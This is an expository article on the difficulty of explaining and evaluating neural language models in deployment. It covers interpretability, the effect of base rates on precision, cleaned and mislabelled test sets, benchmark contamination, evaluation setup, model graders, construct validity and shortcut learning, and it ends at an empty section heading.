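# Why neural language models are hard to explain and to evaluate in deployment

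## Language models, test scores and what a deployer needs to know

A neural language model is a computer program that classifies or produces text by passing it through a network of numerical weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. The term covers small models that do a single job, such as filtering spam, as well as the large language models behind chatbots like ChatGPT. Developers usually judge a model by its score on a prepared set of examples with known answers. An organisation that deploys a model runs it on real inputs, where the outputs affect people or decisions, and needs to know more than the score. It may have to tell a customer why the model turned down an application, and it has to prepare for text unlike anything in the test. Explaining the model's outputs and predicting how it will handle unfamiliar text are both hard, largely because the weights have no labels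 that a person could read.

### From hand-built features to learned ones

This problem was less severe in earlier systems. The simplest text classifiers used hand-written rules, such as marking a review as positive if it contains "love" without "don't" in front. Others added up evidence from features, which are measurable properties of the text. In the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) work through a classifier that uses six features to decide whether a film review is favourable. Each feature has a weight for how strongly it counts towards a favourable verdict. Their sample review calls a film hokey and second-rate but also enjoyable and great.

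| Feature | Value in this review | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of positive words | 3 | 2.5 | 7.50 |
| Number of negative words | 2 | −5.0 | −10.00 |
| Contains "no" | 1 | −1.2 | −1.20 |
| Number of words like "I" and "you" | 3 | 0.5 | 1.50 |
| Contains "!" | 0 | 2.0 | 0.00 |
| Logarithm of the review's length | 4.19 | 0.7 | 2.93 |

With a constant of 0.1, the contributions add up to z = 0.83. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Here it gives 0.70, which is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the review is favourable.

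Anyone can audit this sum. If we remove only the length term, z drops to −2.1 and the probability to 0.11. The classification therefore depends on the review's length, which has little to do with whether the writer liked the film. The weights are only a teaching example, but they show that readable features let a person find a bad reason for a prediction in a few minutes.

Such features take a lot of work, though, because somebody has to think of them. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of the same book, describe a list of 6,885 words that people had marked as leaning positive or negative, and a method for handling negation that adds "NOT_" to the start of every word between "didn't" and the next punctuation mark. A neural language model doesn't need people to design its features. It processes text roughly as follows.

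1. Software cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, describe the usual way to build that vocabulary: start with single characters, add the most frequent adjacent pair as a new entry, and repeat until the vocabulary reaches its target size. Common words end up whole and rare ones in fragments.
2. Each piece becomes a vector, a list of numbers whose values come from training.
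3. The vectors pass through many layers of small units. A typical unit computes a weighted sum, much like z above, puts it through a simple function and hands the result to the next layer.
4. The last layer produces probabilities. A classifier has one for each label. A model that writes text has one for every entry in its vocabulary, and the software picks a piece, appends it to the text and runs the whole calculation again.

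The film example uses logistic regression, and Jurafsky and Martin describe a neural network as a series of logistic regression classifiers stacked on top of each other. The arithmetic in each unit is about as simple as the sum in the table, but the network has no equivalent of the table's left-hand column.

Training sets the model's weights. A loss function measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers, and the training procedure uses calculus to find which small change to each weight would reduce the loss fastest, makes that change, and repeats. This process also produces the features in the middle layers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of image models, whose first layers may detect edges and whose deeper layers combine edges into faces or objects. No one specifies these features, and the model can work without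 anyone knowing what they are.

### What a test score measures

Developers divide their labelled examples into a training set for setting the model's weights, a development set for choosing between versions, and a test set, which they hold back until the end. For Serrano and colleagues, the cardinal rule of experiments in the field is that nobody uses the test data for any purpose before the final test. A model that has seen the test data can score well without having learned the task, like a student who has seen the exam paper. The makers of a cleaned test set have also removed or corrected noisy, ambiguous or unusual cases.

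Suppose the job is to find urgent emails. An email that the model flags is a true positive if it really is urgent and a false positive if it is not. An urgent email that the model misses is a false negative. The standard scores follow from these counts:

Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

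In an invented example from Jurafsky and Martin, a mail sorter flags 19 emails as urgent, and 8 of them are. The full set contains 16 urgent emails. Precision is 8/19, or 0.42, recall is 8/16, or 0.50, and F1 is 0.46. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 give an F1 of 0.18, while their ordinary average is 0.5. A deployer who is more concerned about missed cases than false alarms can use the general form, Fβ = (β² + 1) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall), with β above 1.

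Accuracy, the share of all examples that the model gets right, is a poor measure when the base rate is low, meaning that the cases sought are rare among all inputs. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a pie company looking for the 100 tweets in a million that mention its pies. A classifier that labels every tweet "not about pie" has an accuracy of 99.99%, but its recall is zero because it finds none of the 100.

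All of these figures describe the test examples, and they apply to other text only as far as it resembles the test. Even a small change of subject can matter. Serrano and colleagues point out that "runs for a long time" is praise for a battery-operated toothbrush but may not be for a film. Researchers call a difference between the test inputs and those in use a distribution shift.

### Black boxes and the meanings of interpretability

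People often call neural language models black boxes. Anyone who has the file can print out every weight, but the printout would not help explain the model. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, and Serrano and colleagues compare the situation to sitting in a cockpit with thousands of knobs and no training. To their knowledge, nobody has useful intuition about how to set any particular one. A weight in the film-review classifier is meaningful because it applies to a meaningful feature, whereas a weight deep inside a network multiplies the output of another unit, and neither the weight nor the unit comes with a description.

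People usually say that language models lack "interpretability", but they use the word to mean several different things. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) tries to separate these meanings, and observes that people demand interpretability when performance on a test set fails to capture what matters in use. One example is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. This was correct for the data, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withheld the care that had lowered their risk.

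Lipton's main division is between transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc interpretability, which concerns what else people can learn from a model once it exists. Under transparency he put three notions:

- Simulatability means that a person could take in the entire model at once and step through its calculation in reasonable time. The six-feature classifier passes. A version with 100,000 features would not, although the formula is the same.
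- Decomposability means that each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. Even in simple models that meaning can be fragile. The link between vaccination and flu risk may come out positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or immune deficiency.
- Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, which make their decision from a weighted sum of features, mathematicians can prove that training settles on a unique solution. Lipton found no comparable assurance for deep networks.

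A linear model with thousands of heavily engineered features can therefore be harder to follow than a compact neural network, so it is too simple to say that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. Lipton also doubted that models should always have to be transparent, since that requirement could rule out some that would improve medical care. A survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), treats his three notions of transparency as levels, with simulatability as the most demanding. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by them, while describing interpretability as ill-defined. A large language model does badly on all three, although its inputs are at least ordinary words.

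That leaves post-hoc methods, such as a written justification, a display of similar past cases, or a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the output. Many of these explain one output rather than the whole model. The film-review table contains both kinds of explanation. Its weights describe how the classifier treats any review, while its contributions explain the verdict on this one. For a neural network, a deployer may get something like the contributions but no equivalent of the weights, and those contributions may hold only for that exact input. Lipton notes that moving a single pixel in an image can produce a very different map of what mattered.

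Post-hoc explanations can also mislead. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose actions in a game and researchers trained a second model to explain the strategy in words, using explanations from human players. The second model's explanations could sound right even if they didn't match what the first model was doing. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and it is faithful if it accurately reflects what made the model produce its output.

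### Explanation and deployment as a joint problem

In *Evolving AI from Research to Real Life*, Mannarswamy and Roy (2018) were early in treating unexplained answers and unreliable behaviour in use as parts of one problem. They compared AI systems with doctors, whom we expect to explain their decisions, see through misleading symptoms, and decide as well in California as they did in Ohio. We also expect another doctor with the same evidence to reach the same conclusion. They argued that AI systems were far from meeting these expectations. Deep learning had replaced hand-designed features that helped people understand predictions, and they quoted the computational linguist Kenneth Church on the resulting papers: "I did it, I did it, I did it, but I don't know how!"

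Mannarswamy and Roy give striking but anecdotal examples of fragility. One public demonstration system for judging whether one sentence follows from another predicted, with 92% confidence, that "John killed Mary" implies "Mary killed John". A project to use IBM's Watson at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas reportedly failed at a loss of $62 million. Among several reported causes, they single out the months of training and carefully formatted data that Watson needed for each new task.

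The paper suggests that full interpretability may be out of reach, because people reason in concepts and networks operate on numbers, and translating between them may lose information. It adds that interpretability might make systems easier to attack. These claims are conjecture, as the paper reports no experiments, but they explain why it emphasizes controlled release so heavily.

Mannarswamy and Roy proposed releasing AI systems that replace human decisions in phases, as is done with new vaccines. A vaccine goes through four stages. T1 covers laboratory work, animal studies and limited human trials. T2 consists of tightly controlled trials of safety and efficacy. At T3 the regulator authorises general use and monitors adverse reactions, and at T4 health authorities evaluate the accumulated data and set policy. Mannarswamy and Roy wanted stricter control for riskier uses of AI, much as some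 drugs need a prescription and others do not. They also proposed an advisory board to review large deployments and a system for reporting harm after release.

The analogy has one weakness. People receive the same vaccine that went through the trials, whereas the owner of a language model can change it at any time. Mannarswamy and Roy did allow that AI might need different stages, but they wrote just before this problem became pressing.

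### From single tasks to general models

In 2018 a typical language system did one task, and its developer had a labelled data set for that task. Large language models have since taken over many of these tasks. A company that wants to sort film reviews can now type an instruction, paste in a review and get a label back, without training a model itself. Often the company has no copy of the model. Its software sends text to the provider's computers through an application programming interface (API) and receives text in return, so the company cannot inspect the model's internal workings.

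This makes testing harder in several ways. The wording of the instruction affects the output, so a score applies to a model used with a particular prompt. Providers often treat their training data as a trade secret, and Serrano and colleagues observe that outsiders without access to the data cannot tell whether it included the test. They also note that people have found thousands of uses that bear little resemblance to the tasks in standard research evaluations.

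It has also become less clear what is being tested. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with filters, web access and other software. Developers keep changing these systems after release in response to feedback. A deployer can avoid some of this by downloading an open-weight model and keeping it unchanged, though the weights will be no easier to interpret.

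### Four questions for a deployer

Someone who has to decide whether such a model is fit for use needs answers to four questions.

1. Does it work on our inputs? Precision and recall answer this for the test set. For the deployer's own text, the answer also depends on the base rate, on any distribution shift, and on whether the model relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the data without being what the task is about.
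2. Why did it give this answer? A rejected loan applicant may ask this, and so may an engineer who is looking for a fault. A plausible explanation might satisfy the applicant, but both of them need a faithful one.
3. How often can it fail? A test score is an estimate from a limited number of examples. A performance guarantee goes further: it is a bound on the model's error that somebody has proved, or that holds with a stated probability, under stated assumptions. Some bounds are vacuous, meaning true but uninformative, like a promise that the error rate will not exceed 100%.
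4. Will it stay as good? Providers update models, the world supplies new topics, and people adapt to the system that judges them. Lipton gives the example of credit scoring, where borrowers can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits, without becoming any more able to repay.

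## What precision and recall on a cleaned test set show

Suppose a medical practice wants software to pick out urgent messages from patients. A supplier offers a classifier and reports how it did on a test set of 1,000 messages, 200 of them urgent. In this invented example the results are:

| | Urgent | Not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the message | 180 | 20 |
| Classifier does not flag it | 20 | 780 |

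Precision and recall are both 180/200, or 0.90. The practice now has to work out what these two numbers mean for its own inbox.

### Base rates and margins of error

The test set has a much higher proportion of urgent messages than an ordinary inbox. If 2% of incoming messages are urgent, someone would have to label 10,000 messages to find 200 urgent ones, so people who build test sets often search for the rare cases instead.

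The richer mix does not distort recall, which depends only on the urgent messages, but it does distort precision. On the test, the classifier raised a false alarm on 20 of the 800 non-urgent messages, a rate of 2.5%. Among 10,000 messages in use, 200 are urgent and 9,800 are not. If both rates hold, the classifier flags 180 messages correctly and 245 wrongly, and precision falls to 180/425, or 0.42. The model has not changed at all, yet more than half of its flags are now false alarms. For a recall r, a false-alarm rate f and a base rate b, the general formula is:

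Precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

| Share of messages that are urgent | Precision of the same classifier |
|---|---|
| 20% (the test set) | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.65 |
| 2% | 0.42 |
| 1% | 0.27 |

The classifier would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%, a twelfth of its actual rate, to keep a precision of 0.90 at a base rate of 2%. Accuracy is as misleading here as it was for the pie company, since it rises from 96% on the test to 97% in use even though precision falls.

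A precision of 0.42 may still be acceptable. A nurse who reads the 425 flagged messages first will reach most of the urgent ones early, if the practice has planned for 425 flags rather than the 200 expected from the test precision. A trial with real users would have to test whether nurses keep taking the flags seriously after so many false alarms.

Even the recall of 0.90 is only an estimate. The Wilson method, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, gives a 95% interval of about 0.85 to 0.93 for 180 successes out of 200. In use, the classifier might therefore miss anywhere from 13 to 30 of every 200 urgent messages. The other 800 test messages do nothing to narrow this interval, and halving its width would take roughly four times as many urgent ones. The false-alarm rate has its own interval, from 1.6% to 3.8%, and at a base rate of 2% that alone puts precision anywhere between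 0.32 and 0.53. (Errors far rarer than these need much larger samples.)

Researchers often leave such intervals out. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) found error bars in 10 of 97 papers with model evaluations from a leading language-processing conference. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests with a fixed task and scoring rule) and found that only 16.0% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

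An interval of this kind also accounts only for chance in which messages were sampled for the test. The calculation assumes that the test messages resemble those in use and that every label is correct.

### What cleaning removes

A cleaned test set might contain the message "I have had chest pain since this morning and it is getting worse." A real inbox also contains messages like "chest thing again, worse than b4", which is misspelt and makes full sense only to someone who has read the previous message. Test makers have reason to drop such a message, because an annotator who sees it alone cannot label it with confidence. They also have reason to drop a message that switches halfway into a language the annotators do not read, or one on which two nurses disagree.

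Five annotators labelled each of the 3,901 test cases in *HateCheck* (2020), a set of tests for software that detects hate speech. For 22 cases, fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label. To keep only unambiguous labels, the makers dropped those cases and all others from the same templates, 173 in total. This removed only about 4% of the set, but the cases that annotators dispute also tend to be the ones that models get wrong. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) split a test set of offensive language by how far the annotators agreed, and performance dropped sharply as agreement fell. On the most disputed items, F1 was 0.57 at best. The paper warns that a classifier may score well simply because its test lacks hard examples.

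Those classifiers are old, but later results are similar. In *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), a competition on learning from annotators who disagree, systems were again less precise on disputed items. A follow-up on one of its datasets indicated that the annotators had real reasons to disagree, so careless labelling did not explain all of the disagreement. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) studied models that predict each annotator's own answers. The models did worse on annotators who often disagreed with the rest, and how often an annotator disagreed mattered far more than how much data the models had on that person.

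Suppose the makers of the urgent-message test had removed 50 urgent messages because nurses disagreed about them, and that the classifier would have caught 25 of these. Patients will keep sending messages like these after the classifier is deployed. Including them in the test lowers recall from 180/200, or 0.90, to 205/250, or 0.82.

The effect of misspellings and slang is more contested, because large language models handle messy text better than older software did. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) attributes this to their large and varied training data, from which they have learned how everyday phrases correspond to medical terms. But *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that simulated typing errors on the keyboards of several languages made both small and large models perform worse, and that adding more worked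 examples to the prompt did not make them more robust.

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested how such changes affect medical advice. They altered two collections of health questions, one that GPT-4 had generated about cancer patients and one from a Reddit forum, in nine ways that left the medical facts alone. Some changes were mechanical, such as typos, extra spaces or all capitals. Others made the writer sound unsure or dramatic, or swapped or removed the patient's gender. Four models, including GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 3, answered every version three times. The researchers recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to expect some further clinical resource.

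A language model can give different answers to an identical message, so Gourabathina and colleagues compared the effect of each change with the variation from sending the same message again. Averaged over the nine changes, advice about managing at home flipped about 7 percentage points more often than that baseline. With dramatic language, it flipped about 13 points more often. Many of the flips were towards recommending less care. Judged against clinicians' answers, the models wrongly advised patients to manage at home about 4 points more often after the changes (about 2 points for typos alone).

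Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, presumably because mistakes in the other direction became rarer. The same could happen with the urgent-message classifier. If its 20 misses and 20 false alarms became 35 misses and 5 false alarms, it would miss nearly twice as many emergencies, but its accuracy would stay at 96% and its F1 would fall only from 0.90 to 0.89.

In a second experiment, on 1,333 diagnostic cases, accuracy fell by about 7%, both when the model read a written case and when it talked with a simulated patient. Gourabathina told MIT News (*LLMs factor unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*) that developers often train and test these models on medical exam questions, but people then use them for quite different tasks, such as judging how severe a case is.

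One weakness of the study is that Llama-3-8B, a small model, wrote four of the nine alterations and labelled the answers while also being one of the four models tested, although the researchers checked its work by hand. Another is that all four models are now old, and newer ones may well do better. Gourabathina and colleagues claim only that answers change under such edits, not that a given edit always shifts them in the same direction. The change in answers is enough reason for a deployer to include some uncorrected messages in the test.

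### Wrong answer keys and leaked test items

Some of the labels in the test set may be wrong. Suppose that 10 of the 20 false alarms were really urgent messages that an annotator had marked as routine. Precision on the test would then be 0.95, and the false-alarm rate would be about 1.3%, half the measured rate. In an inbox where 2% of messages are urgent, precision would be 0.59 instead of 0.42. Ten wrong labels in a thousand make this much difference because routine messages far outnumber urgent ones in such an inbox, so a small change in the false-alarm rate adds or removes many false alarms.

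SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in 2024, shows how hard it is to get an answer key right. A model reads a description of a fault in real software, writes a fix, and succeeds if the fixed software passes hidden tests, which serve as the answer key. The set was already a cleaned version of an earlier benchmark, since three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove bad ones.

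OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description did not specify. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the description, so a working correction that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

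OpenAI picked these problems because a model kept failing them, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 problems, so at least 16% of the full set is faulty.

Faults of this type make a model look worse than it is, but tests can also be too lenient. OpenAI at first advised developers to switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, including some with tests so thin that an incomplete fix passes. Human reviewers named thin tests as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, while a largely automated review put the figure at 4.1%.

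Leaked test items usually raise a model's score. SWE-bench Verified draws on public code that many AI developers use for training. When OpenAI had one of its models question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. This is good evidence that the models were trained on test material, but it does not show how many points this added to their scores.

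Bean and colleagues expect leaks even when developers act in good faith. They also describe a slower process in which researchers keep refining their methods on the same benchmark until the methods suit that benchmark in particular. Their advice includes keeping some items private and checking for leaks when the benchmark is first built. Leaks are less of a risk for a medical practice than for most benchmark makers, since its patients' messages should never have been on the public web.

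### How the test set-up changes the score

A large language model's score also depends on how the test is run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, examined this in *Why benchmarking is hard* using GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. It found that four widely used testing programs word the instruction differently and use different default settings for temperature, which controls how random the output is. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one model, the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%.

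The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reported this range as evidence of how much the configuration matters. It left out that the differences were not statistically significant with only 198 questions. Epoch AI saw similar variation across repeated runs of the same configuration. It also notes that developers' published scores on this benchmark match those from independent runs.

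Prompts mattered much more for older models. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested five models on another set of science questions, using two common prompt styles. Switching from one style to the other raised Mistral-7B's score from 50.1% to 72.4% and lowered Falcon-7B's from 40.2% to 25.9%, so the gap between the two models grew from 9.9 to 46.5 points.

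Some models work as agents, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor. The software that runs the agent and supplies its tools is called a scaffold. According to Epoch AI, changing only the scaffold moved results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

The largest differences came from providers, the companies that host a model and sell access to it. According to The Decoder's reading of an Epoch AI chart, the open-weight model GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on GPQA-Diamond at two providers and less than 40% at two others. The weights were supposedly the same everywhere, but some providers cut replies short, returned nothing or refused requests because of traffic limits. Epoch AI counted these failures as wrong answers, which it does not normally do in its published scores, so the gap reflects the service much more than the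 model's knowledge of science. This distinction hardly matters for the medical practice, because a message is not flagged if no answer comes back.

Developers also change their testing methods between releases. The forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* notes that on one mathematics test, OpenAI took a majority vote over 64 attempts with its o1 model and over 8 with o3. A practice that calls a model once per message gets no benefit from voting. It should test the model with the prompt, provider and settings it intends to use with patients, and repeat the test when any of these change.

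### Errors with different costs

The supplier's classifier made 20 misses and 20 false alarms. A false alarm takes a few minutes of a nurse's time, whereas a miss might lead to a patient's death, yet swapping the two kinds of error would change neither accuracy nor F1. Hutchinson and colleagues call this the assumption that failure cases are equivalent, and it is common in research. Of the 97 language-processing papers in their sample, 47 reported accuracy and 45 an F-score, but only 25 reported recall.

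Somebody also has to choose the threshold, the probability above which a message is flagged. Suppose a lower threshold would cut the misses among 10,000 messages from 20 to 10 but raise the false alarms from 245 to 600. F1 would drop from 0.58 to 0.38, so anyone who goes by F1 would keep the higher threshold. But the lower one prevents 10 misses and adds 355 false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss is at least 36 times as bad as a false alarm, and most clinicians would probably say it is. Hutchinson and colleagues find F1 hard to interpret for decisions like this. They favour reporting precision and recall together at several thresholds, which leaves people who know the application to weigh misses against false alarms.

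They also doubt that every harm fits on one numerical scale. A missed heart attack and a missed request for a prescription that runs out tomorrow each count as one false negative, and assigning a number to how much worse the first is would be a moral judgement.

An average can also hide differences between groups of patients. The recall of 0.90 might combine 152 out of 160 urgent messages from fluent writers (0.95) with 28 out of 40 from patients who are still learning the language (0.70). To find this out, the practice has to calculate recall for each group, a step that Hutchinson and colleagues rarely saw in the papers they read. Gourabathina and colleagues did compare groups, and found that after they inserted extra spaces into the messages, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones.

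### Scoring free text

Suppose the practice also wants a language model to draft replies. A good reply can take many forms, so there is no single right label to compare it with. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem of evaluating language models. They note that the best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models that people want to evaluate. Test makers can avoid the problem by offering multiple-choice answers, but a model replying to a patient has to write its own answer.

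Precision and recall have rough equivalents for text. If we break a reply into separate statements, precision is the share of its statements that are correct and relevant, and recall is the share of the necessary points that it includes. A draft with eight statements, six of them correct and relevant, that covers three of five necessary points has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.60. Someone has to list the necessary points first. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), for example, used earlier studies, real conversations between patients and clinicians, and advice from doctors and nurses to derive a set of themes that a good reply should contain. The calculation still gives every point equal weight, even if one of the missing points is that the patient should call an ambulance.

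Older automatic measures count the words, or short runs of words, that a reply shares with a reference answer. Hutchinson and colleagues class one of them, BLEU, with precision and another, ROUGE, with recall. If the reference answer is "you should go to hospital now", the reply "you should not go to hospital now" gives the opposite advice but contains all six reference words, so its single-word recall is perfect and its precision is 6/7. The reply "please get emergency care immediately" gives the right advice but scores zero on both because it shares no words with the reference.

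Human graders understand the difference, but they are slow and don't always agree. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies to 51 messages from cancer patients. They preferred drafts from two systems the institution managed to those from Epic, an electronic health records supplier. The advantage was largest in completeness and empathy and smaller in correctness, so a single quality score could have overstated how much safer the preferred drafts were. The clinicians also varied in their ratings and occasionally had concerns about the medical recommendations.

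Many evaluators therefore have a second language model do the grading. Bean and colleagues found this in 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed. A model grader is a classifier, and its errors affect the score. Suppose it approves 95% of acceptable replies and wrongly approves 40% of unacceptable ones. If 90% of a drafting model's replies are acceptable, its score will be 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40, or 89.5%. This is close to the true 90% only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. A worse model with 80% acceptable replies would score 84%, so the measured difference between the models would be 5.5 points instead of 10. Epoch AI warns that the choice of grader can have a sizeable effect on a benchmark score.

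Evaluators can check a model grader by comparing it with people on a sample of replies, but only if the people agree with one another to some extent. *AltRA-Test* (2026) offers a statistical test of whether a model grader can stand in for human annotators, with a margin that widens as the humans disagree more. In its experiments, a grader that answered at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but sometimes passed when agreement was lower. The paper recommends the test only for agreement of at least 0.2. It also reports that a grader that sides with a minority of annotators rarely passes when the majority dominates the pool. The evaluator may want this, but it may also penalise the grader for agreeing with the only specialist in the group.

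### Whether the test measures what it claims

A test with a perfect answer key can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. It was the main subject of the review by Bean and colleagues, a team led from the University of Oxford. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for language model benchmarks. After a keyword search and a first screening by GPT-4o mini, 29 experts read the remaining papers and kept 445.

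About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions concerned something contested, such as "harmlessness". "Urgent" is also open to dispute. It could mean that somebody should read the message within the hour or by the end of the day, and a classifier trained on one meaning will seem to make mistakes when tested on the other.

The tasks were often remote from real use. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their items from easily available data. Bean and colleagues cite a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers easy to work with, so a good score does not predict how a model will do with larger ones. Some benchmarks also require a strict output format, and a model that gets the format wrong may fail a question it could have answered.

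Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid. Such evidence can come from correlations with other tests: scores should correlate with scores on tests of the same ability, but not with scores on tests of unrelated abilities. About a third of the articles compared their benchmark with similar ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) has since adapted the idea of checking these correlations to examine 56 AI benchmarks.

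The Oxford-led review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some of the most influential. Two reviewers independently read a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The general pattern fits the findings of Hutchinson and colleagues from an earlier and much smaller sample, in which 78 of the 97 language-processing papers tested models on data from the same source as the training data.

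A good score can still be informative. Bean and colleagues applied their own checklist to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math problems. They judged it generally valid for measuring how well a model solves such problems, although leaks have probably raised scores. They also asked for more clarity when people treat the results as evidence of general logical reasoning.

If the labels are sound and the test messages did not leak into the training data, the supplier's precision and recall of 0.90 show that the classifier can separate urgent from routine messages of the kind in the test. The result is not luck, since a program that flagged 200 of the 1,000 messages at random would score about 0.20 on both measures. The practice can also use the scores to compare the classifier fairly with others tested on the same messages in the same way. The scores don't show whether the classifier recognises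 dangerous symptoms or relies on a shortcut, such as the phrase "as soon as possible". Finding out requires tests of single abilities.

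## Testing whether the model solves the task or uses a shortcut

The supplier's classifier caught 180 of the 200 urgent messages in the test. Suppose that nearly all of these contained "as soon as possible" or a similar phrase, and that hardly any routine messages did. A program that only searched for such phrases would score about as well, but it would miss a patient who writes "my left arm has gone numb and I can't find my words". So we can't tell from the test score whether the classifier recognizes urgency or only detects these phrases.

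Training tends to produce shortcuts of this kind because it changes the weights in whatever way reduces the loss, and a cue that is right in 98% of the training examples removes most of the loss on its own. The test set usually comes from the same source as the training set, so the cue works there too. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) mentions a network that recognised monkeys accurately in typical pictures but could label a monkey holding a guitar as a human. In its training pictures, guitars appeared with people but not with monkeys.

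Much of the research on shortcuts in text uses natural language inference. In this task, a model receives a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and a second sentence called the hypothesis. It has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, which is labelled "neutral".

### Training a model on part of the input

If a task requires two pieces of information, a model that receives only one should do little better than guessing. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to SNLI, a large inference data set. SNLI's makers had shown crowd workers an image caption as the premise and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

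Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. It chose the right label 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a similar data set with more varied text, its accuracy was about 53%, against a baseline of about 35%.

The workers' wording contained clues to the label. Some wrote false sentences by using a negative word like "nobody" or by describing people as sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. True sentences tended to be short and general, with "animal" in place of "dog". Neutral ones often added a reason or an adjective that readers could not confirm from the caption. The instructions may have contributed, since their example described the two running dogs as "animals outdoors".

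Other data sets have the same problem. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019), Poliak and colleagues found that classifiers that were not shown the premise beat the most-common-label baseline on six of ten inference data sets. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports the same experiment on hypotheses written by large language models instead of crowd workers, and the classifiers again did well without the premise. Classifiers trained on one language model's sentences also did much better on other language models' sentences than on sentences by people, so the models may produce similar clues. A medical practice that asks a chatbot to write its test messages could end up with many such clues in its test.

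These results show that the data contains a shortcut, but a particular model may not use it. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into "easy" examples, which their classifier had got right without the premise, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. They then tested three inference models that received the full input. The best of them scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap of about 21 points suggests that the model relied heavily on the clues. But 72.7% is far better than guessing, and some of the hard examples may be difficult for other reasons.

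Deleting the easy examples from a dataset can create new shortcuts. If we remove every contradiction containing "no", the remaining sentences with "no" are mostly true or neutral, so the word becomes a clue for those labels instead. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the labels.

The medical practice could train a small classifier on only the length and closing line of each message. If its precision and recall reached 0.60, far above the 0.20 expected from random flagging, the test set would contain a strong clue that has little to do with symptoms. A score near 0.20 would not rule out other shortcuts, because some depend on the whole message.

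### Cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer

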